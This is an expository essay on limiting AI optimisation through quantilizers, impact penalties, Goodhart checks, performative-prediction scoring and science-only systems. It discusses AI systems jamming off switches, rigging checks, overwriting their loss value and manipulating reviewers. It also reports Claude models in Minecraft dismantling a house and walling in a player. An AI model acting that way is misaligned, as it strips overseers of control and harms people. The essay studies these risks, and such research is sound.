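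In a typical case, a user asked for a reply to a customer and the agent also commented on a linked internal ticket. The comment did not help the reply reach the customer, so the agent seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do rather than tried to optimise the wider world. This is only weak evidence for Ngo's view, because the models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and none of the benchmark's four kinds of trap was an obstacle whose removal would have helped them.

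### Plans that are good enough

If training can't be trusted to produce a small-scale goal, designers could change how the system chooses between plans. A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected score reaches a threshold $t$:

$$\mathbb{E}[U(f(a))] \ge t$$

With $t = 0.95$, the careful plan at 0.99 and the fortress at 0.999 are both acceptable. The rule does not rank them, so the choice may depend on which one the search finds first. Raising the threshold to 0.995 makes things worse, because it rules out the careful plan and leaves the fortress.

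Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a stricter rule, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a distribution $\gamma$ over ordinary plans, such as how likely a competent scientist would be to follow each one. It ranks the plans by expected score, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of those at random. Ignoring ties, it chooses plan $a$ with probability

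$$\pi_q(a) = \begin{cases}\gamma(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No plan therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was before. If $c(a)$ is the harm that plan $a$ causes, and harm is never negative, then

$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

Suppose an ordinary scientist's plan has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. A quantilizer that picks from the best 1% has at most a hundred times that chance, or one in ten thousand. The designers need only be confident that ordinary people rarely choose disastrous plans, even if they can't tell which plans those are. *when to use quantilization* illustrates this intuition with a teacher who may forget to penalise some mistakes, but shouldn't forget the ones they often make. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating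 Specification-Gaming?*, describes the method as a compromise between imitating demonstrations and optimising an imperfect goal. At $q = 1$ it is pure imitation, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches maximisation.

The strawberry task is a bad fit for this guarantee because no ordinary scientist can do it. Suppose one ordinary plan in a billion would work. To succeed half the time, the quantilizer has to pick from the best two in a billion, so the limit on its risk is 500 million times one in a million, or 500. That limit is useless, since a probability can't exceed 1. If one ordinary plan in a thousand worked, the same calculation would give a limit of one in 2,000. Quantilizers are therefore most reassuring for work that people can already do occasionally.

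Long tasks cause another problem, because MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly when they make repeated choices. If a system picks from the best 1% at every step, a sequence of two steps can become 10,000 times as likely, and a sequence of three can become a million times as likely. At that point, the method no longer protects against a one-in-a-million disaster. The designers also need a suitable distribution to start from. A very accurate model of a scientist might predict the next step with near certainty, and then the best 1% of its predictions is just that step.

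Developers already use a similar method called best-of-$n$, which takes $n$ answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. No answer becomes more than $n$ times as likely as before, so the quantilizer's limit applies with $n$ in place of $1/q$. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true quality of the chosen answer first rises and then falls as the selection gets stronger. The paper includes an algorithm, HedgeTune, for finding how strong the selection should be.

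*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried softer selection on models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. It generated 75 candidate actions and chose among them at random, favouring those with high scores. Without selection, the safe completion rate was 43.8% and the violation rate was 10.3%. The better settings improved on this by about 8 or 9 points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No setting was best on both measures under every type of scoring error. The theoretical limit on the violation rate was not useful here, because 75 times 10.3% is far more than 100%.

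### Charging for impact

An impact penalty puts a price on large changes of every kind, so designers don't have to list the forbidden ones. Attainable utility preservation, the best-known version, charges an agent for changing its ability to reach other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ as

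$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\right|$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The designers pick $N$ other goals, which can be arbitrary. $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do at goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. $\lambda$ scales the penalty. The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, so it penalizes acquiring an army of guards as well as breaking things.

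Suppose there is one other goal, and the agent could achieve it with probability 0.3. Inventing the biotechnology for the strawberries raises this to 0.6, since such technology has many uses. Building guards then raises it to 0.7. The invention incurs a penalty of $0.3\lambda$ and makes a score of 0.99 possible, while the guards incur a further $0.1\lambda$ and add only 0.009 to the score. The penalty works as intended if $\lambda$ is between 0.09 and 3.3. If $\lambda$ is lower, the agent builds the guards, and if it is higher, the agent doesn't attempt the strawberries. Real designers don't know these figures in advance, and a task that requires powerful new technology uses up much of the impact they are willing to allow.

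The main early test used SafeLife, a set of computer games in which patterns of cells grow and die on a grid. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the games and concluded that impact penalties needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues studied this the following year, using agents that earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. The reward did not depend on green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been if the agent had done nothing.

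The penalised agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used what it saw to train a network that compressed its view of the game into a single number, and raising that number became the agent's one "other goal". The agent spent a million steps learning how its actions affected this goal. It then trained on the actual task while $\lambda$ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The results below compare it with an agent trained by the same learning method without a penalty.

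| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in an easy, static world | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A single, more or less arbitrary goal had a surprisingly large effect. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes many different goals harder to reach, so that a reduced ability to reach almost any one of them is a useful warning. But adding more goals didn't help as they had expected, and they couldn't fully explain why. The agent became more cautious when they raised the final penalty weight, $\lambda$, to 0.5, and it stopped moving entirely at still higher values.

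These experiments show that a general penalty can make an agent less destructive without a list of what to protect. They provide little evidence about fortresses or off switches, because nobody in SafeLife can interrupt the agent. Turner and colleagues also warn that the penalty shapes only what an agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still do serious damage before then.

### Penalties for language-model agents

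Later researchers have tried penalties on language models. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents asked one another for favours, some of which were traps that could harm a team that wasn't present. A penalty for harming the absent team cut the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the agents asking for help fell by the same amount, so some of the safety came from helping less. Automatic feedback about errors an agent's changes had caused seemed to let agents keep granting favours in safer ways.

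*RLVP* (2026) penalised agents in training for breaking specific rules, such as changing something before reading it. This cut harmful actions about sixfold on one benchmark, although the model rarely solved that benchmark with or without the penalty. Specific rules are easier to check than general impact, but they again require someone to list what the agent shouldn't do.

The closest modern relative of the SafeLife penalty comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the agent's ability to reach other goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models. An action costs more the further its scores are from those of a cautious default, such as doing nothing. Their method also adjusts the size of the charge as the agent works:

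$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss from the latest action, $\alpha$ is the average loss that the user will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a loss of 1 raises the charge by 0.095, and each harmless action lowers it by 0.005. After one failure, it takes nineteen harmless actions to bring the charge back to where it was.

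This method substantially reduced violations while preserving reward on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that counts unethical acts. Overman and Bayati prove that average losses converge to the user's target or below, even in hostile conditions. This guarantee is attractive for mistakes that people can repair, but it protects much less well against an agent that disables its off switch, because the penalty rises only after a loss has occurred.

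### What the penalty compares

An impact penalty has to compare the agent's effects with some baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what the agent does. The simplest baseline is the world as it was at the start, but this penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. Turner and colleagues tested a penalty of roughly this kind. In the SafeLife task where new cells appeared at random, the agent wandered and usually earned no reward.

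Another baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. This avoids penalizing the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the weather, but it can give the agent a reason to undo its own work. After the agent has collected its reward for making the second strawberry, the strawberry still counts as a difference from the baseline. If the penalty continues, the agent can reduce it by destroying the strawberry.

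A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing from the present moment. The agent then gets no penalty for leaving the strawberry on the plate, but may get one for destroying it. Turner and colleagues use this baseline, as does *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), partly because it avoids penalizing the agent repeatedly for the effects of one action. However, the agent has to foresee those effects when it acts. If it starts a machine that will flood the building tomorrow, then by the next step doing nothing also leads to the flood, so the agent gets no penalty for letting it happen. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss distant effects, and that in some environments the agent has no option to do nothing.

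The penalty in the 2025 paper applies only to negative changes. This seems sensible for a household robot, since nobody wants to penalise it for making a room more useful. But it also means the strawberry agent is no longer penalised for gaining power, which was the main reason to expect the penalty to stop it from building a fortress.

Delegation is harder to deal with. Suppose the agent builds a helper that has no impact penalty. If the agent can command the helper, its own chance of reaching some other goal might rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and the penalty would apply. But the agent could design the helper to work only on the strawberries and to keep the agent's own chance at exactly 0.6. The penalty would then be zero, whatever the helper did to the rest of the world. Designers could try to penalize changes in the helper's abilities too, but they would first need a reliable way to tell which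 of the agent's creations are helpers.

MIRI raises a similar objection to satisficers, because building a maximiser is an extremely effective way to reach a threshold. Quantilizers are less vulnerable to this objection. If ordinary people hardly ever hand their work to an unrestricted maximiser, a quantilizer will hardly ever do so either, even when it would raise the score. This protection weakens as delegating to powerful AI systems becomes more common.

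### Detecting an over-optimised plan

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Detect Goodhart and shut down* proposes to detect when this has happened to an AI's goal, using an idea from machine learning. Engineers test a model on data they kept out of its training, because a model that has only learned a quirk of the training data will usually fail the test. Similarly, the AI's designers would describe what they want in many overlapping ways, give the planner some of the descriptions, and use the rest to check its plan.

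The planner's goal for the strawberry covers the copy's appearance, its chemistry, the results of experiments comparing it with the original, the effort the plan takes, how normal the plan looks and the absence of changes outside the room. The designers leave other requirements out of the goal and use them to check the plan. They check the number, type and position of the cells, whether the plan breaks a ban on self-copying nanomachines, and outside quantities such as the world's population and the mass of living things within 100 kilometres. The plan is probably sound if it meets these requirements even though the planner wasn't aiming for them. If it fails, the designers have to rework the goal.

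This breaks down if the planner knows about the check, because a clever planner will treat it as one more obstacle. The proposal therefore makes the check part of what the agent wants:

$$u = \begin{cases} g & \text{if } g \text{ is correctly specified}\\ \text{shut down} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The agent tests whether the goal $g$ is correctly specified by working out what plan it would make if $g$ were its only goal, then checking that plan against requirements the designers held back. The simulated planner has to believe that its plan will be carried out directly, because if it suspects a check, it will write a plan that passes. The proposal also gives shutdown a higher value than success, so an agent able to rig the check would make it fail and shut itself down, which would make the agent useless but fairly safe.

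One commenter objected that people want AIs to find clever, unexpected solutions, which have the same structure as exploits. On this view, people call a surprise Goodharting only when they dislike the result. The author replied that an exploit depends on a gap between the stated goal and what people want, so a check that contains only things people want will block exploits and allow good surprises. The proposal's own examples don't always meet this standard. In a simpler version, where the AI has to make coffee, one check is that it uses the kitchen kettle. The user may expect this without caring about it, so an AI with a better way to heat water would shut down for no good reason.

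Another commenter doubted that the agent would leave the check alone. If the agent has complete and consistent preferences and prefers plan A to plan B, it can't value both plans the same as shutting down, so it will have a reason to influence whether at least one of them passes. The author compared the agent to a patient who leaves a medical test alone because the result shows what to do next. But the patient already wants to be healthy, while the agent has a similar reason to value an accurate result only if the designers have given it the conditional goal. The author admits that building the right kind of belief into an advanced AI could be very difficult, and the proposal includes no experiment.

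The discussion ended with current language models. The author thought they rarely produce extreme solutions, perhaps because they lean towards normal behaviour and so act a little like quantilizers. A commenter disagreed, citing Anthropic's Claude models playing the building game *Minecraft*. When asked to collect wood, Claude took apart somebody's house. When asked to protect a player, it kept teleporting to the player and building walls around them. These anecdotes don't show how often such things happen, but in both cases the request was small and the prompt included no penalty for damaging the house or restricting the player's movement.

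## A forecaster whose forecasts change events

A system that only makes predictions has an even smaller task than copying a strawberry. It builds nothing, and its designers score it only on the accuracy of its predictions. But because people act on its forecasts, the system can improve its score by making the world easier to predict as well as by getting better at predicting it.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story in alignment researcher Abram Demski's essay series *Partial Agency* (2019), is about a company that has built a machine that can predict almost anything. Its staff argue about what the machine will do. An intern points out that if it predicts that stocks will rise, they will rise. Several different forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine would need some way to select one. A mathematician answers that training only moves the machine's outputs closer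 to what was observed, so it might never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast and could keep cycling between forecasts instead. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing something that nobody else expects. Demski later wrote that he didn't stand behind any character's view, and that the ending was partly meant to show that none of them had got it right.

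### A bank run that depends on the forecast

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with an invented run on a bank. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability $p$ that depositors will empty a bank, and the news affects them so strongly that the chance of a run becomes exactly $p$. The forecaster's log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever then happened, so a lower loss is better. The expected loss is

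$$L(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

which is 0.693 if the forecaster says 0.5 and 0.325 if it says 0.9. This is the catalyst planner's entropy formula in different units.

Both forecasts are honest, since runs happen exactly as often as the forecaster says. But a forecaster that chooses its announcement for expected accuracy will prefer 0.9 to 0.5, and will prefer 0.99 to both, since its expected loss is only 0.056. It will be indifferent between 0.9 and 0.1, which have the same expected loss, because the score rewards certainty regardless of whether the bank fails or survives.

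Switching to another standard score doesn't remove the problem. A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster that can't affect the event gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse expected score. For a yes-or-no question, a strictly proper rule makes the expected score of a correct forecast a strictly convex function $G(p)$ of the event's probability $p$, so the score is highest at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$. When forecasts fulfil themselves completely, a forecaster scored by any such rule therefore does best by making the run either certain or impossible. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956.

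Most forecasts have a weaker influence than this. Suppose the chance of a run is 30% if the forecaster announces zero, and rises by half a percentage point for each point announced:

$$f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$$

| Announced probability | Actual chance of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.738 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.638 |
| 0.95 | 0.775 | 0.714 |

A forecast of 0.60 is the only one that is accurate after depositors hear it. But the forecaster gets its best expected score by announcing about 0.82, so it is rewarded for announcing a forecast it knows is too high and for raising the chance of a run by 11 percentage points.

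One suggestion is to ask the forecaster what would happen in a world where nobody has access to such a system. If the chance of a run with no forecast is also 30%, the correct answer is 30%, and the forecaster can't improve its score by frightening anyone. But publishing that answer raises the chance to 45%, so the answer is useful only to someone who remembers that it describes a world without such a system.

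The economist in Demski's story was worried about a different kind of score. Suppose a market pays traders for how much they reduce its log loss, and one trader can secretly make an event 99% likely. If the market already gives the event a 90% probability, the trader's expected gain is 0.07. If the market gives it 50%, the gain is 0.64. The trader gains more by intervening where others are unsure, much as an executive could profit by betting against her own company and then ruining it. Scoring traders against their rivals therefore gives them a reason to surprise those rivals, whereas a forecaster scored on its own accuracy has a reason to make events predictable to everyone.

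Forecasts can also shape events without any clever reasoning. If a shop orders only as many loaves as it expects to sell, and twice as many customers turn up, it still sells the number it forecast, so its record looks perfect although it badly misjudged demand. People also respond directly to predictions about themselves. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) found that AI predictions could change how people reasoned about their own choices, and that predictions from a human expert had a stronger effect.

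### Paying a forecaster to be honest

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied how far a better scoring rule could solve this. They call a prediction a fixed point if it matches the expert's beliefs once the prediction has been made. In the bank example, 0.60 is the only fixed point. They show that the report with the best expected score generally isn't a fixed point, and they give limits on how inaccurate that report can be.

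The size of the distortion is easy to work out for a yes-or-no question. If the best announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\frac{G'(p)}{G''(p)}$$

where $f'(p)$ measures how strongly the announcement moves the event. The right-hand side is about 0.11 under the log score. Designers can shrink it by choosing a score for which $G'$ is small compared with $G''$. For example, $G(p) = e^{50p}/50$ makes the ratio 0.02. The forecaster then does best by announcing 0.62, and the actual chance of a run is 0.61.

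Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a question has two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is bounded, designers can bring the best report as close as they like to a fixed point. But the score in this example is awkward to use. Its scale is about 70 billion times larger near 0.6 than near 0.1, so a few questions with high probabilities would outweigh all the others.

They also prove that no scoring rule can do this in general when there are more than two outcomes. That excludes many useful questions, such as whether a bank will suffer a run, merge with a rival or get a government rescue. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that strictly proper rules can reward an expert for manipulating the world. Chan built a simple class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits, but that model also covers only yes-or-no predictions.

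Another option is to change how the forecaster chooses its forecast. A forecast is *performatively stable* if the forecaster couldn't improve its expected score by changing the forecast while the chances of the outcomes stayed fixed. Announcing 0.82 fails this test, because if the chance of a run were fixed at 0.71, announcing 0.71 would score better. Announcing 0.60 passes. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this standard gives the forecaster a reason to report fixed points. The forecaster must ignore its own influence on the outcome when it calculates its expected score.

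### Changing beliefs to fit the world

Similarly, people who want true beliefs change a belief when it disagrees with reality. Demski calls this *partial agency* in his essay of the same name. A full agent uses every available way to achieve its aim, while a partial agent ignores some of them. A forecaster with full agency would change its beliefs to fit the world and also change the world to fit its beliefs. On Demski's account, an agent that respects its off switch is also partial, since it ignores one way of getting what it wants.

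The engineering version is a *stop-gradient*. Training usually works by finding the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the system's output changed slightly, and then adjusting the system to reduce the loss. For the bank forecast, with $q = f(p)$ as the actual chance of a run, the full gradient is

$$\frac{dL}{dp} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial p} + \frac{\partial L}{\partial q}\,f'(p)$$

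The first part measures how well the forecast fits the present chance of a run, and the part containing $f'$ measures the benefit of changing that chance. A stop-gradient drops the $f'$ part. At the honest forecast of 0.60, the first part is zero and the $f'$ part is about −0.20. Training on the full gradient would therefore raise the forecast to about 0.82, while training with the stop-gradient leaves it at 0.60.

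Engineers often get this without trying. In supervised learning, a network makes a prediction, receives the correct answer and changes its parameters to make that answer more likely next time. The training procedure treats the answer as given, even if the prediction helped to bring it about. If forecasting a probability makes the event happen with exactly that probability, the average parameter change is zero whatever the forecast, so training has no tendency to move the forecast from 0.5 to 0.9. The mathematician in the story has the better argument on this point.

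A network's answer to one question might also affect another question. Suppose a network could make question 2 much easier by giving a slightly worse answer to question 1. Training on question 2 strengthens whatever parts of the network produced the good answer there, but it does not specifically strengthen the parts that made the question easy. Training on question 1 weakens those parts, because they made that answer worse. Other parts can benefit from the easier question without being weakened by training on question 1, so over time they should displace the parts that do the manipulating. *Partial Agency* notes that the manipulation may still survive if the same parts happen to manipulate question 1 and exploit question 2, though Demski considers this situation fragile.

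Reinforcement learning differs because it gives earlier actions credit for later rewards, so it can teach a system to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Developers can make a system myopic by shortening the period over which it receives credit, but this isn't enough for the bank forecast. The announcement and the run are part of the same question, so even a forecaster that considered only that question would choose 0.9 over 0.5. Developers also have to train it in a way that ignores the announcement's effect on the answer.

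### Doubts about a forecaster that can reason

Demski had long expected attempts to build partial agents to fail. If a process selects systems for their results, a system that uses every route to those results should eventually outperform one that ignores some routes. If the process can't detect a route, it also can't penalize a system for using it. Demski thought full agency should follow from instrumental convergence, and that engineers who tried to prevent it would be working against immense pressure.

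A reader of the essay added that a model able to reason could work all of this out. If it were trying to maximise some simple function of the world's history, it would see that ignoring a route lowered the value it achieved, and it would stop ignoring that route. Demski replied that he claimed only that training can encourage partial agency while the rules of the game remain intact. He accepted that a very intelligent system might change the rules.

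The disagreement depends on what goal a network learns. If forecasts don't affect events during training, a network whose goal is to describe the world correctly will get the same score as one whose goal is to make its forecasts match events by any means. Ngo raised the same problem about small-scale and large-scale goals. A stop-gradient ensures that training doesn't reward manipulation, but this doesn't show how a network will behave when manipulation becomes possible.

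In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai imagined a network that aimed to minimise the loss value the training program stored in the computer's memory. Such a network would give excellent answers until it became capable enough to take over the computer and overwrite the value. Another commenter thought this very unlikely, because the network would need a complicated model of its own computer to have that aim, and training tends to find simpler aims. Wei Dai wondered whether enough training on varied questions would eventually favour the complicated aim anyway, since it fits the loss more closely. A third commenter suggested that a network might start out aiming for accurate answers, learn that these always agree with what is in the memory, and gradually shift to aiming for the right contents in the memory instead.

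Demski's tentative answer to his own doubts is that learning needs repetition. A system has to face similar situations many times and get feedback on each, so the feedback tends to cover only a limited stretch of its behaviour. He concludes that selection processes encourage partial agency by default, though he doesn't claim that every learning algorithm produces partial agents. He says he doesn't know of a training set-up that encourages full agency.

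This seems a good answer to the worry about selection, at least for ordinary supervised learning. It is a weaker answer to the worry about reasoning, because the argument about the two questions assumes that the manipulating parts of a network compete with the rest of it. Demski himself notes that a network might develop a single coherent planner, which could give short-sighted answers during training while having longer-term aims.

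### Experiments on hidden incentives

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested which training methods keep a system from exploiting its influence. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive. This can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the collision it predicted. It becomes a problem when a system uses such changes to raise its score in a way its designers didn't intend. An incentive is *hidden* if the system learns to behave as though the incentive weren't there.

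They built two deliberately tiny tests. In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so guessing zero for both gives the lowest expected error on each step. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the second number but removes all the variance of the first, so it reduces total error in the long run whenever that variance is greater than 0.25. A learner that accepts the extra error to make the first number predictable fails the test.

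The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always adds half a point to the agent's score on the current step but takes a full point off the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The designers want the agent to care only about the current step, so it passes by defecting. Cooperating would show that it had started giving up points now to get more later.

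Ordinary training almost never revealed the hidden incentive in either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which developers use to tune a learning algorithm's settings. It trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, even though the score for each step hadn't changed.

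The researchers identified two probable causes. One is that selection works over a longer period than each learner's training, so a learner that makes an early sacrifice may survive because of the later benefit. When they replaced population-based training with a different outer method that added up rewards, the agents again learned to cooperate, but only if the method counted more than one step. The other is a misleading correlation. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a step ago, so cooperation tends to appear in its records beside good rewards. This correlation can mislead Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, even without any outer selection. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent that was supposed to consider only the current step cooperated about 80–90% of the time.

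These failures add to the four conditions for interference by showing that a system that can't plan may still learn to interfere if something outside it selects for the results. The agent in the prisoner's dilemma with population-based training consisted of a single adjustable number. It had no world model and didn't represent its future self as an obstacle or an ally. The selection process found the profitable behaviour by trying many learners and keeping the ones that did well.

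Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this with *context swapping*. They gave each learner its own copy of the environment and moved the learners between copies during training, so any sacrifice a learner made benefited the rival that arrived next. This cut the unwanted behaviour to nearly its ordinary level in both tests. The main exception was with ten learners and selection after every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

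The last experiment simulated a news service. A small neural network chose which article to show in the top position and tried to predict which article the user would click. Seeing a topic at the top made that type of user more interested in it. Users became more likely to return if they liked what they saw and less likely if they didn't. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning about its users, by changing their interests, or by driving away those whose clicks were hard to predict.

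The researchers ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra change appeared only in networks with accuracy above 60%. Below that, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Context swapping didn't work well in this experiment.

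The simulation can't show how much real news services change their readers, because the researchers built the influence into it. Users' interests shifted under ordinary training too, but the simulation does show that an extra layer of selection can increase the shift without any change in the stated goal. The result above 60% is also a reason not to rely on tests of weak systems, since a weak recommender would have made population-based training look safer than ordinary training.

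### Language models as forecasters

Developers now train language models to forecast real events, and some of their methods adjust only the model, not the events it forecasts. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), a model produced pairs of reasoned forecasts for the same question. The researchers ranked each pair by how close the forecasts came to the actual outcome and trained the model to prefer the better one. This improved its forecasts enough to match those of larger frontier models. Both forecasts in a pair were judged against the same outcome, so neither could rank higher by changing it. This is reassuring about what the training rewards, but the method doesn't test what the model would do if it knew people would act on its forecast.

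The risk returns if developers choose between models by their record in public use. Suppose two versions of a forecaster are used on banks whose depositors believe its forecasts. One version tends to announce a 0.5 probability of a bank run and the other 0.9, and neither has the goal of influencing anyone. Over many banks, both are perfectly calibrated, but their average log losses are 0.693 and 0.325. A developer who keeps the version with the lower loss is doing population-based training by hand, with two learners, and has selected the version that causes more bank runs.

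Some designers of purely predictive AI have noticed the problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a system without goals called Scientist AI, warns that an AI maximising its long-term accuracy might try to make the world more predictable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) rules out choosing between versions of a predictor by the errors they make after deployment. When several forecasts would each come true if issued, it calls for explicit, audited criteria to choose between them.

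We can't tell from the forecasting method or these designs how strongly a current language model would steer events if given the chance. To test this directly, experimenters could have several versions of a model publish forecasts to people who could act on them, keep the versions with the best records, and compare them with a control group whose forecasts nobody saw. If the published forecasts became more accurate and the hidden ones didn't, the models would be getting better at changing what people do. The experimenters could then check whether the models' reasoning mentioned the readers.

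## A science system kept ignorant of people

An AI that knows nothing about people can't plan to frighten or deceive them. Some alignment researchers have therefore proposed building systems that excel at physics and engineering but do not model people. This is meant to remove the first condition for interference, that the system represents the obstacle. Designers would not need to find the right goal or penalty. But the proposal works only if a system can do powerful science without learning about people and will stay ignorant of them while doing it.

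### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant set out the case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They use "human models" to mean models of what people value, approve of or do. Much safety research relies on them because human preferences are too complicated to write down.

Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about checking a system's work. Suppose an AI designs a transport network for an invented city, and the design looks good and comes with persuasive arguments. Reviewers can trust it more if the AI doesn't know what they like. If the AI does know, it may tailor the design to them, and a bad design that looks good may be easier to find than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, which measures knowledge fairly well until students prepare by studying past papers.

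Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose half of the designs are good and reviewers approve 95% of those. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, about 90% of the approved designs are good. If the system has learned to get 80% of its bad designs past them, that share falls to about 54%.

A system without human models can still end up fooling its reviewers. When reviewers reject a flawed design, engineers adjust the system and try again, which can gradually select for versions that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only from one version to the next, while a system with a human model can aim for the reviewers' approval throughout its search.

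They also worry about programming errors. If someone accidentally reverses the sign of a puzzle-solving AI's goal, it will avoid solving puzzles. The same error in an AI that accurately models human preferences could make it pursue whatever people most want to avoid. A good model of people also helps a system predict what its operators will overlook. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts people might contain smaller agents with their own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human models make such agents only slightly more likely.

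They acknowledge that the proposal has drawbacks. A transport network is for people, so it is hard to specify a good one without describing its passengers. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. They advise deciding early whether to model people at all, because a system that models people should do it very well. They suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated worlds would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

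### What overseers can tell apart

By February 2021, when Garrabrant discussed the idea with Rohin Shah, his main reason for it had changed. He thought that with perhaps twenty years of serious effort, researchers who inspect a system's internal workings might learn to distinguish thought about physics from thought about people. He had no hope that they could tell whether a system was modeling people for legitimate reasons or to manipulate them. A ban on all thought about people would be broader than necessary, but overseers might be able to enforce it.

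Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder as the permitted thoughts get closer to manipulation. He argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, with physics requiring little such modeling and marketing a lot.

During the conversation, he also accepted that the kind of feedback matters. When people judge how a system reasons as well as what it concludes, they give it more information about themselves. For physics, Shah guessed that this might multiply the human information in the system by ten, a figure he said he had made up. For marketing, it might add 1%. Designers could withhold such feedback to keep a physics system more ignorant of people, but the system would then have to use something like evolution to discover how to reason, and might reason in ways that nobody could follow. Garrabrant did not claim to know which risk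 was worse, but he thought they were different enough that researchers should work on both.

Shah agreed that ignorance would probably protect people from a system somewhat more intelligent than they are, because it would have to model its operators to secretly plan against them. For arbitrarily intelligent systems, he found the science-only design more frightening than one trained with human oversight. A system with goals may want more resources, which gives it a reason to study the outside world, including people. It could learn about them very quickly and then act against them. Training with human oversight offers at least some hope that the system has learned to help. Garrabrant replied that he didn't want to use such systems forever. He imagined using one to develop a technology, such as brain scanning, that would make safer approaches possible.

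Garrabrant was also unsure whether powerful work requires a system to think about agents. The system might have to reason about choices and plans in general to direct its own thinking well. A participant in the discussion pointed out that a system with this knowledge could attack whoever was running its computer without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant thought that many safety plans would fail if the dangerous parts of agency were unavoidable. Shah agreed that such a design should probably exclude thought about agents in general too.

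Jamming the switch requires even less knowledge. The catalyst planner has to know that the switch exists and that runs sometimes stop, but not that a person presses it. Keeping a system ignorant of people therefore does more to prevent it from manipulating them than to prevent it from jamming the switch.

### The shape of the Earth

Nate Soares doubts that this ignorance would last. He argues that if deceiving the operators would help an AI, its developers have three options. They can change the world so that deception no longer helps, keep the AI from noticing that it does, or keep the AI from acting on that knowledge. The science-only proposal takes the second option. Soares objects that truths are connected, so the AI could infer the hidden fact from others it knows.

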